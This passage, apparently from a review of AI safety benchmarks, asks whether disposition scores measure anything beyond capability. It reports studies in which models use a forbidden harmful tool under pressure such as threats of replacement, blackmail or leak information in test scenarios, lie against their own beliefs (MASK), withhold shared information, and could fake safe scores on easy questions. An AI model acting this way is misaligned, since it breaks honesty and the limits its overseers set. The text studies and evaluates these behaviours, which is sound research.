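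The Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, is a more current capability score that combines 41 benchmarks. It can compare models that were never run on the same tests because it estimates each test's difficulty using other models that were run on both sets of tests. Among the ability benchmarks that share enough models for a comparison, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of .73, close to the .675 average of 2024. It warns that the range of release dates inflates such figures, since models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

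#### What ability benchmarks share beyond general capability

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the index. The first component accounts for about half the variance and gives every benchmark a positive weight. The second is only slightly larger than one would expect from random data. Models that score high on it are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and relatively poor at vision and some advanced mathematics. The title calls this second component "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, made by Anthropic, while the five lowest all came from OpenAI.

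The analysis covers only ability benchmarks, so "Claudiness" isn't a safety trait. It matters for safety scores because a single capability score leaves out this difference between developers. If a benchmark of safe behaviour in agents depends partly on skill at agentic tasks, Claude models would score higher on it than their general capability predicts. A researcher who controlled only for general capability could then mistake the extra skill for a better disposition.

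Epoch AI also considers why one dimension explains so much of the variation in benchmark scores. A single underlying ability may drive performance on all the tests, or developers may be working to improve each ability separately. The second component is slight evidence for separate improvement, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models didn't also become exceptional at mathematics. If abilities need separate investment, safety properties probably do too, which weakens the case for relying on scale to improve them.

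#### Propensity under pressure

Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) designed *PropensityBench* to keep ability out of the score. They gave an AI agent a task and two tools, either of which could supposedly complete it. They told the agent what harm one of the tools would do and forbade its use. The permitted tool always returned an error. The agent then received up to 12 messages that increased the pressure, for example with a closer deadline or a threat to replace the agent. A model's score is the percentage of scenarios in which it ever used the forbidden tool.

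Across 12 models, the average score was 19 percent without pressure and 47 percent with it. Under pressure, OpenAI's o3 had the lowest score, 10.5 percent, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, 79 percent. When asked whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, the models answered no in more than 99 percent of cases on average. This is better evidence for separating moral knowledge from conduct than the contrast between ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI, because the knowledge and the conduct concern the same scenarios.

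A model's ability to spot the expected answer may still affect its scores. OpenAI's o4-mini used the forbidden tool in 16 percent of scenarios when the tool had an alarming name, and in 59 percent when it had a harmless name but carried the same warning about its consequences.

Sehwag and colleagues conclude that capability is "largely decoupled" from propensity because their scores correlated only about .10 with the models' Chatbot Arena ratings. Even the direction of the correlation is uncertain, because their text describes a correlation with safety, while the chart caption describes one with the propensity score, which measures the opposite of safety. With 12 models, the 95 percent interval runs from about −.5 to .6, so the data are compatible with a moderately strong relation in either direction. Arena is also a rough measure of capability. It correlated .62 with the 2024 capability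 score, and Ren and colleagues had classified it under alignment.

The developer seems to matter. All three Google models used the forbidden tool in at least 68 percent of scenarios, while all four OpenAI models used it in at most 46 percent. Within OpenAI's o-series, the smaller models used the tool more often than o3, but Gemini 2.5 Pro used it more often than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Pooling models from different companies could hide opposite trends like these, although two or three models per company are too few to establish them.

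#### An audit of agent-safety benchmarks

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four benchmarks for AI agents, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. They measured capability as the average of standardized MMLU and GPQA scores, which reflects knowledge more than skill with tools. They treat their analyses as exploratory.

One of the benchmarks, R-Judge, tests whether models can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of an agent's actions. Its correlation with MMLU was .71 when the score gave equal weight to identifying unsafe and safe records, but .16 when it counted only safe records correctly identified as safe. The benchmark's official score is also flawed, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would get .69, higher than five of the 21 models scored.

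AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, and it counts a failed attempt as safe. Of the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score but was one of the weakest on GPQA. It may have scored well on AgentHarm partly because it was unable to complete the harmful tasks.

Wang and colleagues also show that correlations from a few models can mislead. Across all 18 of their models, R-Judge scores for clearing safe records correlated .02 with AgentHarm safety. In the first seven models the correlation was −.64, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of caution. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of .50 or stronger in either direction.

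The correlation between capability and safety was also unstable. In one test, models faced fictional situations in which they could resort to blackmail or leak information. Avoiding these actions correlated −.44 with capability in 21 models, but −.16 in an enlarged sample of 40. The correlation between capability and resisting jailbreaks rose from .08 to .34. Both changes could be due to chance. Developers' models still differed after adjustment for capability, as in PropensityBench, and differed more in resisting jailbreaks than in avoiding blackmail and leaking.

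Unlike the 2024 audit, this one compared benchmark scores with results on separate tests. After controlling for capability, Wang and colleagues found no sign that R-Judge, AgentHarm or a third benchmark, InjecAgent, helped to predict success at customer-service tasks. But with about 20 models, they were likely to detect a partial correlation only if it was above roughly .60. With capability controlled, AgentHarm scores correlated .72 with resistance to jailbreaks. AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both score compliance with harmful requests, so this correlation is stronger evidence that they measure the same thing than that either predicts what an agent will do in use.

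## Cooperation scores and capability across AI models

Cooperation scores usually come from games in which a model's choices affect both its own payoff and another player's. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 language models from seven developers play 38 such games, for a total of 51,906 trials.

Ten of the games test cooperation, and four of these are versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In the standard version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A player therefore always scores more in a single round by defecting, but two players who keep cooperating score more over time than two who keep defecting. The models had access to the full history of play and the total number of rounds, usually ten.

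Average cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The models differed much less in coordination games, where both players gain by making matching choices, and in games of strategic depth, which test how far ahead a player reasons. The standard deviation was 52 percent of the mean for cooperation, according to the published rates, compared with 6 percent for coordination and 11 percent for strategic depth. Affonso describes the range in cooperation as 48-fold, but it falls to 11-fold without GPT-5 Nano.

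Affonso concludes that the developer is the main predictor of cooperation and that cooperation "cannot be inferred from capability benchmarks". If the second claim were right, a cooperation score would have a good chance of predicting something that a capability score doesn't. But the paper doesn't report a correlation between cooperation and any capability benchmark. Results from the coordination games can't replace that correlation, because models that differ greatly in general ability score nearly the same on them.

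### Developer or capability?

For the claim about developers, Affonso cites a table of averages for each developer. The table doesn't compare these averages with model size or generation, and some of them don't match the rates published for individual models. For example, it lists Anthropic at 55.2 percent, but the six Anthropic models average 60.2 percent. The figures below were recalculated from the 25 individual rates and don't appear in the paper.

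The developer accounts for 40 percent of the variance in cooperation between models, but sorting the 25 models at random into seven groups of the same sizes would account for 25 percent on average. The F-statistic is 1.98 on 6 and 18 degrees of freedom, and chance would produce a value at least that large about one time in eight. Most of the difference between developers comes from Anthropic, whose models average 60 percent, compared with 33 percent for all the others.

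A rough measure of capability does about as well. Affonso classes nine of the 25 models as frontier models, and most of the other 16 are developers' cheaper versions. The frontier models cooperated 55 percent of the time on average and the others 30 percent. This division accounts for 36 percent of the variance, while a random split would account for about 4 percent. Frontier models also cooperated more at all three developers with models in both groups, by 31 points at Anthropic, 19 at OpenAI and 16 at Google.

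As in a study of incremental validity, each predictor can be tested for what it adds to the other. Adding the frontier division to the developer raises the explained variance from 40 to 61 percent, a gain that would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred. Adding the developer to the frontier division raises it from 36 to 61 percent, but this takes six predictors instead of one, and the gain is within the range of chance. These data therefore support a link with capability more than they support the claim that the developer matters most.

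#### Different opponents

The two groups' results aren't directly comparable because the tests differed. The 16 smaller models played one another, themselves and a set of fixed strategies, with five trials for each combination of game and opponent. The frontier models played only the fixed strategies, which included always cooperating and tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the opponent's last move), with one trial for each combination.

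This matters because most of the models respond to what their opponent does. Affonso reports how often each model cooperated after its opponent had cooperated and after its opponent had defected. These figures imply that the opponent had just cooperated in 66 percent of the frontier models' rounds, but in only 44 percent of the smaller models' rounds.

| Average cooperation rate | Frontier models | Smaller models |
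|---|---|---|
| After the opponent cooperated | 75% | 47% |
| After the opponent defected | 4% | 9% |
| With equal weight on both | 39% | 28% |

Giving both situations equal weight reduces the gap between the groups from 25 points to 11, and the share of variance that group membership explains from 36 to 17 percent. This probably corrects too much, because an opponent that plays tit-for-tat cooperates more with a model that cooperates. The frontier models' opponents were therefore more cooperative partly because the frontier models themselves cooperated.

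In the first two rows, the frontier models cooperated more with cooperators and slightly less with defectors, so they weren't simply more generous. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 percent of the time after cooperation and 5 percent after defection, which is close to tit-for-tat. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B cooperated less after cooperation (14 percent) than after defection (22 percent). Telling cooperators from defectors is partly a skill, so a cooperation rate based on repeated games is likely to reflect some ability.

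### Opposite trends within and between model families

The link with capability looks quite different depending on which models are compared. The table gives some of the published cooperation rates.

| Models compared | Cooperation rates |
|---|---|
| *Larger models of the same generation* | |
| GPT-4.1 Nano, Mini, full size | 15.1%, 38.5%, 53.7% |
| GPT-5 Nano, Mini | 1.5%, 6.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, Sonnet, Opus | 39.8%, 69.0%, 70.4% |
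| Gemini 3 Flash, Pro | 56.8%, 56.2% |
| *Newer models of similar size* | |
| GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-5 Mini | 50.3%, 38.5%, 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.0, 2.5 and 3 Flash | 8.3%, 28.5%, 56.8% |
| GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4 | 23.0%, 48.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro | 56.2%, 35.7% |

Within a generation, larger models usually cooperated more. Differences in opponents can't explain all of this, because the Nano and Mini models faced the same ones. Cooperation didn't change in a consistent direction across generations. OpenAI's small models cooperated less with each release, while Google's Flash models cooperated more. The larger models of both companies then moved the opposite way, so even one developer's trend is a poor guide to how much its next model will cooperate.

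Opposite trends in different model families can cancel out when researchers pool the models. Suppose each new generation of OpenAI's Mini models and Google's Flash models is one step more capable than the last. Cooperation then falls as capability rises among the three OpenAI models (r = −.97) and increases with capability among the three Google models (r is almost 1). Across all six models, the correlation is .05. A researcher who saw only this pooled correlation would miss both trends and conclude that cooperation is unrelated to capability.

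A low pooled correlation would therefore be weak support for Affonso's claim. Anyone with capability scores for the 25 models could calculate that correlation from the published rates, but with so few models, even a correlation of zero would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about −.4 to .4. Researchers would also need to let the relation differ between developers, as in the interaction models from personnel research, but most developers have too few models for that.

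Changes in cooperation between versions matter to a firm whether or not they are related to capability. Cooperation fell from 50 percent in GPT-4o Mini to 6 percent in GPT-5 Mini, so defection rose from 50 to 94 percent. Affonso mistakenly warns that a firm making this upgrade would get a model that defects 33 times as often, when the rate didn't quite double. That is still a large change for a firm that expected the new model to behave like the old one.

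### When restraint pays

Some cooperation tests reward a selfish player for holding back, provided the player can work out the consequences. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces one such test, GovSim. In its fishing scenario, five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches and then discuss them. The remaining stock doubles, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons remain, it collapses permanently. A run lasts at most 12 months. Two other scenarios, about pasture and river pollution, use the same arithmetic.

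Starting with a full lake, each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely, or 120 tons over the year. If each takes 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and no one catches any more. Even an agent that overfishes alone can reduce its own total catch. If it takes 20 tons in the first month while the others take 10, it gains 10 tons, but only 80 tons are available in the second month. If the group then fishes sustainably, each agent's share falls from 10 to 8 tons for the remaining 11 months, so the agent that overfished loses 22 tons over that period.

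Stronger models did better at sustaining the resource. OpenAI's GPT-4o kept it going for the full 12 months in 53 percent of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47 percent and GPT-4 Turbo in 40 percent. For eight of the 13 models in the main comparison, the resource lasted less than two months on average and never reached 12 months.

Piatti and colleagues also gave the models four sets of problems about the same scenarios, such as calculating how much the group could take without reducing the stock. Accuracy on each set explained between 69 and 92 percent of the variance in survival time. The 92 percent comes from a test in which models chose their own catch, so it could reflect willingness to limit the catch as well as skill. But the two tests that asked models to calculate the limit have correct answers, and accuracy on them explained 76 and 82 percent. Because so many models failed almost immediately,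 these figures mostly reflect the gap between them and the few stronger models.

An experiment with a hint also suggests that the weaker models failed at calculation. Telling the agents how much they could each catch without shrinking the stocks lengthened survival by four months on average, though the hint included no request to be considerate. A GovSim score from 2024 therefore largely measures capability and would probably add little to an existing capability score. Researchers still use the simulation, as in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), but the models of 2024 are a poor guide to how much scores now depend on ability.

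### When restraint costs something

In a public goods game, more ability can mean less cooperation. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a version in which four players each decide once whether to contribute points to a shared pot. The pot is doubled and split equally, so a player gets back only half a point for each point contributed. The group earns the most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping their own points.

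The study compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials, and its reasoning model o1 in 20. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed in all 100, and its reasoning version in 2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly changed, contributing in 99 trials without extended reasoning and 93 with it.

Reasoning also lowered cooperation within a single model. When Li and Shirado made GPT-4o work through 15 steps before deciding, its contribution rate fell from 96 to 33 percent. A cooperation score therefore depends on how a model is run as well as on its training. A firm that tests a model without extended reasoning and then uses it with extended reasoning may get quite different behaviour.

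Whether this counts as a failure of ability depends on whether the model's own payoff or the group's matters. o1, the reasoning model, was better than GPT-4o at finding the selfish choice in each round. In groups that mixed the two models over ten rounds, o1 earned more by keeping its points while GPT-4o contributed. But groups of only o1 earned an average of 740 points, compared with 3,932 for groups of only GPT-4o.

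Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and in each round every copy could contribute up to 20 tokens. They could also join a group whose members could reward or punish one another. Four ordinary models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, while the reasoning models contributed between 5.4 and 12.6.

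Among the reasoning models, though, more reasoning didn't mean smaller contributions. OpenAI's o3-mini contributed 9.3 tokens at its low reasoning setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The high-setting figure comes from a single run, so the increase may be chance, but these results don't support a simple rule that reasoning makes models selfish.

Affonso's data don't support such a rule either. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 40 percent of the time without extended reasoning and 39 percent with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 29 percent of the time without it and 27 percent with it. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated slightly more than its ordinary model V3. This may be because all the models in that study wrote out some reasoning before each choice. If a few written steps are enough to reduce cooperation, as they were for GPT-4o, most of the drop had already happened in the ordinary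 models.

#### Scores that don't agree

The three studies also differ on which models cooperate. The table shows contributions, as a percentage of the maximum, for models that appear in more than one study.

| Model | Affonso, ten repeated games | Li and Shirado, one-shot public goods game | Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, repeated public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8% | 100% | – |
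| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | – | 94% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 23% | 72% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37% | 0% | – |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50% | – | 74% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash is one of the most cooperative models in one study and one of the least cooperative in another. Llama 3.3 70B contributed the most in the game with rewards and punishments but ranks near the bottom in Affonso's results. The games differ in their payoffs, their length and the information the models had about the future, and any of these could affect how much a model cooperates.

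These measures disagree, though measures of the same trait should agree. Different cooperation scores may therefore correlate quite differently with capability. A firm also can't assume that a model's score in one game will predict its conduct in another, let alone in a negotiation with a supplier.

### Questions with a right answer

Some tests score a model's answers about social situations instead of its choices in a game. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) wrote 153 branching stories for *SOCIALEVAL*, which gives each model two scores. The first is the percentage of stories in which the main character achieves the intended goal when the model picks that character's lines from a short list. The second is the percentage of correct answers to 2,493 multiple-choice questions about which line shows a particular social skill. One of the five groups of skills is called cooperation.

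Accuracy on the cooperation questions rises with model size. In English, the four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, scored 71.2, 72.5, 72.6 and 73.5 percent. Llama 3.1 scored 57.6 percent at 8 billion parameters and 73.6 percent at 70 billion.

The cooperation questions also seem to measure little that is specific to cooperation. A second group of questions covers self-management, which includes completing social tasks. The published English scores for the two groups rank the 19 models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of .97. If one general ability drives both scores, treating the cooperation score as a measure of cooperative disposition would be a jangle fallacy.

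A model can lose points on the story score for being too agreeable. Chen and colleagues found that models often chose kind or positive lines even when these led the character to fail, while people adjusted their behaviour to the goal. The score measures success in social situations, some of which call for competition or conflict, so it shouldn't be read as a measure of willingness to cooperate.

Four models took both this test and the games run by Li and Shirado.

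| | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation questions answered correctly | 76% | 81% | 78% | 82% |
| Goal achieved in stories about cooperation | 56% | 56% | 56% | 57% |
| Contributed to the public good | 96% | 20% | 23% | 0% |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 95% | 16% | 3% | 0% |

Each reasoning model answered more of the cooperation questions correctly than the ordinary model from the same developer, but cooperated less in both games. A firm looking for the more cooperative of GPT-4o and o1 would choose o1 based on the questions and GPT-4o based on the games. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule, but the results fit the earlier contrast between moral knowledge and moral conduct.

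### Which cooperation scores follow capability

Scores for choosing the right answer correlate most clearly with capability. So do scores from games like GovSim, where even a selfish player will limit its use of the shared resource if it calculates well. In one-shot games, where cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff, reasoning models have often scored lower, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet is an exception. Ordinary repeated games fall in between, because cooperating can benefit a player while the other player can still respond.

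Players lose that incentive in the last round of a repeated game if they know it is the last. In Affonso's results, frontier models with similar average cooperation rates behaved differently in this round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54 percent of ninth rounds but never in the tenth, which was the last. GPT-4.1 fell from 47 to 1.5 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 barely changed, ending at 57 and 59 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 65 to 56 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 61 to 32. Human players usually cooperate in 10 to 20 percent of final rounds.

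Affonso suggests that the Claude models treat cooperation as worthwhile for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may not have reasoned backwards from the end of the game. A model that copies its opponent's last move regardless of how many rounds remain would produce much the same figures. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could ask the models which choice has the higher payoff in the final round. If a model correctly answers that defecting does, but cooperates anyway, its cooperation in that round is much better evidence of disposition than its average over all ten rounds.

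## Experiments that separate willingness from competence

Statistical control removes ability from a disposition score after the test, and it removes only the ability that the capability score measures. Researchers can instead design the test to separate ability from disposition. They might have software do the part that takes skill, or find out what a model knows before testing what it does with that knowledge. The hint in GovSim worked a little like the first method, because it spared the weaker models a calculation.

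### A game in which helping is free

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) built a cooperation test on this principle in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*. Ten copies of one model play the staff of a company for 20 rounds. The company has 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and each agent starts with its own set. Every agent always has two open tasks, each requiring four specific pieces. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as it likes. A public directory shows who holds what.

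An agent earns money only from the tasks it submits. Sending a piece is free and the sender keeps a copy, so sharing neither raises nor lowers the sender's revenue. Every agent is instructed to cooperate and to maximize the group's revenue. *CoopEval* (2026) found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas, where a player does better by defecting. In this experiment, a selfish agent gains nothing directly by withholding a piece, and an agent that follows its instructions should share.

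The best strategy is to request every missing piece, answer every request truthfully and submit each task as soon as it is complete. An agent can then finish two tasks every two rounds, or 200 tasks for the group. A program that followed this strategy averaged 204, and the scores below are percentages of that average.

Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time to find the cause of a shortfall. The cooperation score comes from a condition in which software requests every missing piece and the agents decide whether to send it. The competence score comes from a condition in which software truthfully answers every request, so the agents only have to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks.

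| Model | Baseline | Cooperation (requests automated) | Competence (sharing automated) | Requests answered at baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% | 108.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 87.7% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% | 52.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% | 65.9% |
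| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% | 77.0% |

The last column exceeds 100 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro because it also counts useful pieces that nobody had requested.

Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3 both score poorly as team members at baseline, but the other columns show that they fail for opposite reasons. Flash's group does well once software makes the requests, while o3's group does well only once software does the sharing.

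### Does the cooperation score measure willingness?

The evidence of unwillingness is strongest for o3. Yadav and colleagues searched the private notes that agents wrote each round for talk of withholding, leverage or putting their own tasks first. They found it in 39 percent of o3's notes and in none of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip".

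Another o3 agent planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need". But a sender keeps a copy of whatever it sends, so the agent would have lost nothing by sending first. At least some of o3's withholding may therefore come from misunderstanding the rules, which is a failure of competence.

The evidence for o3-mini is much weaker. At baseline it answered 95 percent of requests, and its group completed half of the possible tasks. When software took over the requests, the group's score fell to 17 percent, although the agents had less to do. In its private notes, o3-mini almost never mentioned withholding or leverage. Perhaps the automatic requests, which went out every round, gave the agents too many messages to handle.

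The cooperation score is supposed to measure willingness to share, but it also depends on whether agents submit their own tasks. With requests automated, o3's agents submitted 43 percent of the tasks for which they held all the pieces, and o3-mini's submitted 61 percent. Both models submitted every such task when sharing was automatic, so they knew how. Whatever the reason for the missed submissions, they lowered both models' scores. If o3 had submitted all the tasks it could, its cooperation score would have roughly doubled.

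If both columns measured willingness to share, the cooperation score should also agree with the percentage of requests answered at baseline, but across the eight models the two correlate at only .38.

### Which remedies helped

Yadav and colleagues then tried three ways to improve each model's baseline performance. In the first, they gave the model explicit instructions for the best strategy. In the second, they paid the sender a bonus of $1,000 for each piece it shared, a tenth of the value of a task. In the third, they reduced visibility by hiding the other agents' revenues, the public notices and the agent's own earlier notes. The table gives the average number of tasks completed.

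| Model | Baseline | Explicit instructions | Bonus for sharing | Reduced visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |

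The bonus nearly tripled o3's output. A bonus doesn't make a model more skilled, so this result is better evidence of unwillingness than the private notes are. But the bonus may also have drawn the agents' attention to sharing.

Yadav and colleagues argue that instructions help models that lack competence and bonuses help models that lack cooperation. Only o3 clearly fits the claim about bonuses. GPT-5 Mini scored 95 percent on competence and 19 percent on cooperation, yet it gained more from the instructions than from the bonus. This isn't surprising, because the instructions also included sending information to anyone who requested it. A model that withholds information because it fails to infer that sharing helps the group needs to be told this and doesn't need a bonus.

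Reduced visibility more than doubled GPT-4.1 Mini's output, but only to 12 percent of the maximum. Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to perform worse with reduced visibility, perhaps because the agents lost track of the group's progress, but its results varied so much between runs that the drop could be chance.

### Capability and cooperation in eight models

Yadav and colleagues found a correlation of only .16 between the models' Chatbot Arena ratings and their baseline performance, and they conclude that capability does not predict cooperation. With eight models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −.61 to .78, so the data are compatible with a strong relation in either direction. Only a correlation above about .71 would have been statistically significant.

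Baseline performance is also the wrong outcome for this claim, since it depends on competence as well as cooperation. The cooperation score would have been better, despite its faults. Yadav and colleagues stress that o3 did much worse at baseline than the weaker o3-mini, but their cooperation scores are nearly the same, 15 and 17 percent, so that score doesn't capture the baseline difference.

Arena ratings are also only a rough measure of capability. Sehwag and colleagues used them too, so the similarly weak correlation they found for PropensityBench adds less support than it seems to.

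### What cooperation adds to competence

The published scores are enough to calculate an increment, with baseline performance as the criterion. The figures below come from that calculation and don't appear in the paper.

| Predictors | R² | Adjusted R² | Typical error for a held-out model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | .30 | .18 | 25 points |
| Competence and cooperation | .83 | .76 | 14 points |

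Adding the cooperation score raises R from .55 to .91, a gain that chance would produce about one time in a hundred. The last column shows the error when each model is predicted with an equation fitted to the other seven. With competence alone, that error is barely smaller than the 26 points from guessing the average of the other seven. Cooperation alone explains 39 percent of the variance. Together, the two scores explain more than the sum of their separate shares because they correlate slightly negatively (−.17), a mild case of the reciprocal suppression described earlier.

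An increment of 53 percentage points is far larger than anything in personnel selection, but it is weak evidence that cooperation scores predict behaviour. The predictors and the outcome come from the same game, and the two conditions that supply the predictors are the baseline game with one part automated. A group completes tasks at baseline only if its agents both request and share, so scores for those two parts were almost bound to predict the baseline result.

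The result also depends heavily on individual models. Without GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation between competence and baseline performance falls from .55 to −.38. The full equation also predicts about 35 percent for both o3 and o3-mini because their scores are so similar, but the actual figures were 17 and 50 percent.

Eight models are also too few to settle whether the two scores add or multiply. Their product alone explains 76 percent of the variance. Multiplying makes more sense here than it did for employees, because a group that never requests anything gains nothing from willing sharers.

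### Telling lies from mistakes

Honesty tests face a similar problem, because a false answer can be a lie or a mistake. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by asking about each fact more than once. Suppose a model says, when asked neutrally, that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent. Another prompt then asks it for a press statement that would be more persuasive if the rate were lower. If the model writes that the rate was below 5 percent, the benchmark counts this as a lie because it contradicts the model's own answer. The team behind the benchmark overlaps with the one behind the 2024 safetywashing audit.

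The test measures honesty by comparing the model's statement under pressure with its belief, and accuracy by comparing that belief with the truth. A model that is wrong about the poverty rate can still be honest if it gives the same wrong answer under pressure.

To determine what a model believes, the researchers ask it the neutral question three times and, for facts with two possible answers, add two related questions. If the answers are inconsistent, they record that the model has no belief. An evasive answer under pressure doesn't count as a lie. Another AI model classifies the answers, and its final verdicts agreed with human labels in 86 percent of 150 examples. When the researchers later asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether it had lied, its answers matched the benchmark's verdict in 84 percent of cases.

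Grok 2 lied in 63 percent of the full set's 1,500 examples, GPT-4o in 45 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27 percent. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a correlation of .87) but less honest (−.60).

Some models with equal accuracy behaved very differently under pressure. Grok 2 and Llama 3.1 405B were both about 72 percent accurate, but the Llama model lied much less often, in 28 percent of examples. A disposition score could help a buyer choose between such models, because they are equally accurate.

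#### Ability still affects the honesty score

The honesty score is the percentage of examples in which a model did not lie. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied least, in 13 percent of examples. But it was explicitly honest in only 14 percent, and in the rest it was evasive or had no consistent belief to contradict. Inability can also improve AgentHarm scores.

Ren and colleagues checked this by removing the examples for which a model had no belief. The negative correlation between honesty and training computation weakened but didn't disappear. They also tried a stricter score, which counts a model as lying if it lies at least once in ten attempts. With the same examples removed, that score had no correlation with training computation.

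A further check, not in the paper, uses its published scores for 32 models. The percentage of lies correlates .70 with accuracy, while the percentage of explicitly honest answers correlates .21, or .08 without Claude 3.7 Sonnet. More accurate models therefore evade less or have more beliefs, and the additional answers are mostly lies. Among answers that were either lies or explicitly honest, the honest share falls as accuracy rises (r = −.54).

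Size alone doesn't determine how often a model lies. In the Qwen 2.5 family, lying rose from 15 percent in the smallest model to 49 percent in the largest. In the Llama 3.1 family, it rose from 24 percent at 8 billion parameters to 44 percent at 70 billion, then fell to 28 percent at 405 billion.

MASK therefore separates honesty from accuracy within each example, but the two scores can still correlate across models. The separation also doesn't show that the honesty score predicts anything outside the test. Ren and colleagues found that models that placed a higher value on honest outcomes in a separate set of choices lied less, with a correlation of −.52 when all examples were included. This supports the idea that MASK measures a disposition, but choices between described outcomes are also a test and don't measure how models behave in use.

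### Changing the disposition of one model

Models from different developers differ in many ways besides ability and disposition. Researchers can avoid these other differences by changing the disposition of a single model, provided that its ability stays the same.

The simplest way to separate willingness from competence is to change the instruction. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 chose misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions less than 1 percent of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, but 99 percent of the time when asked what a misaligned AI would choose. The model could recognize the misaligned answers, so inability to identify them doesn't explain its low score under the first instruction. The result also shows that the questions are easy to see through, so a model could easily fake a safe score.

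In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models instructions that ranged from strongly biased in one direction to strongly biased in the other. They kept the questions easy so that ability would hardly limit the scores. For example, a question about risk might offer a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 percent chance of $30 and a 1 percent chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average ($15), but a very cautious model would take the $10 and a reckless one would try for the $500.

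For most models and traits, the measured tendency followed the instruction closely, with correlations of .90 or more, but there were exceptions, such as .12 for one model's introversion. It is hard to tell whether such a low correlation reflects a disposition that overrode the instruction or an inability to follow it, so even this method doesn't completely remove the effect of ability.

#### Fine-tuning with a check on ability

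Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, changes a model more deeply than an instruction does. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) used it to give three small models each of 11 characters. When users told the models to stop role-playing, the fine-tuned ones kept their characters more reliably than those instructed to adopt them. The paper also tested ability on five benchmarks for three of the characters. The table gives scores on one of these benchmarks, the MMLU exam questions.

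| Model | Original | "Flourishing" (puts humanity's good first) | "Loving" | "Misaligned" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.4% | 64.1% | 65.3% | 53.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.1% | 74.2% | 74.4% | 73.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.6% | 59.5% | 59.2% | 56.8% |

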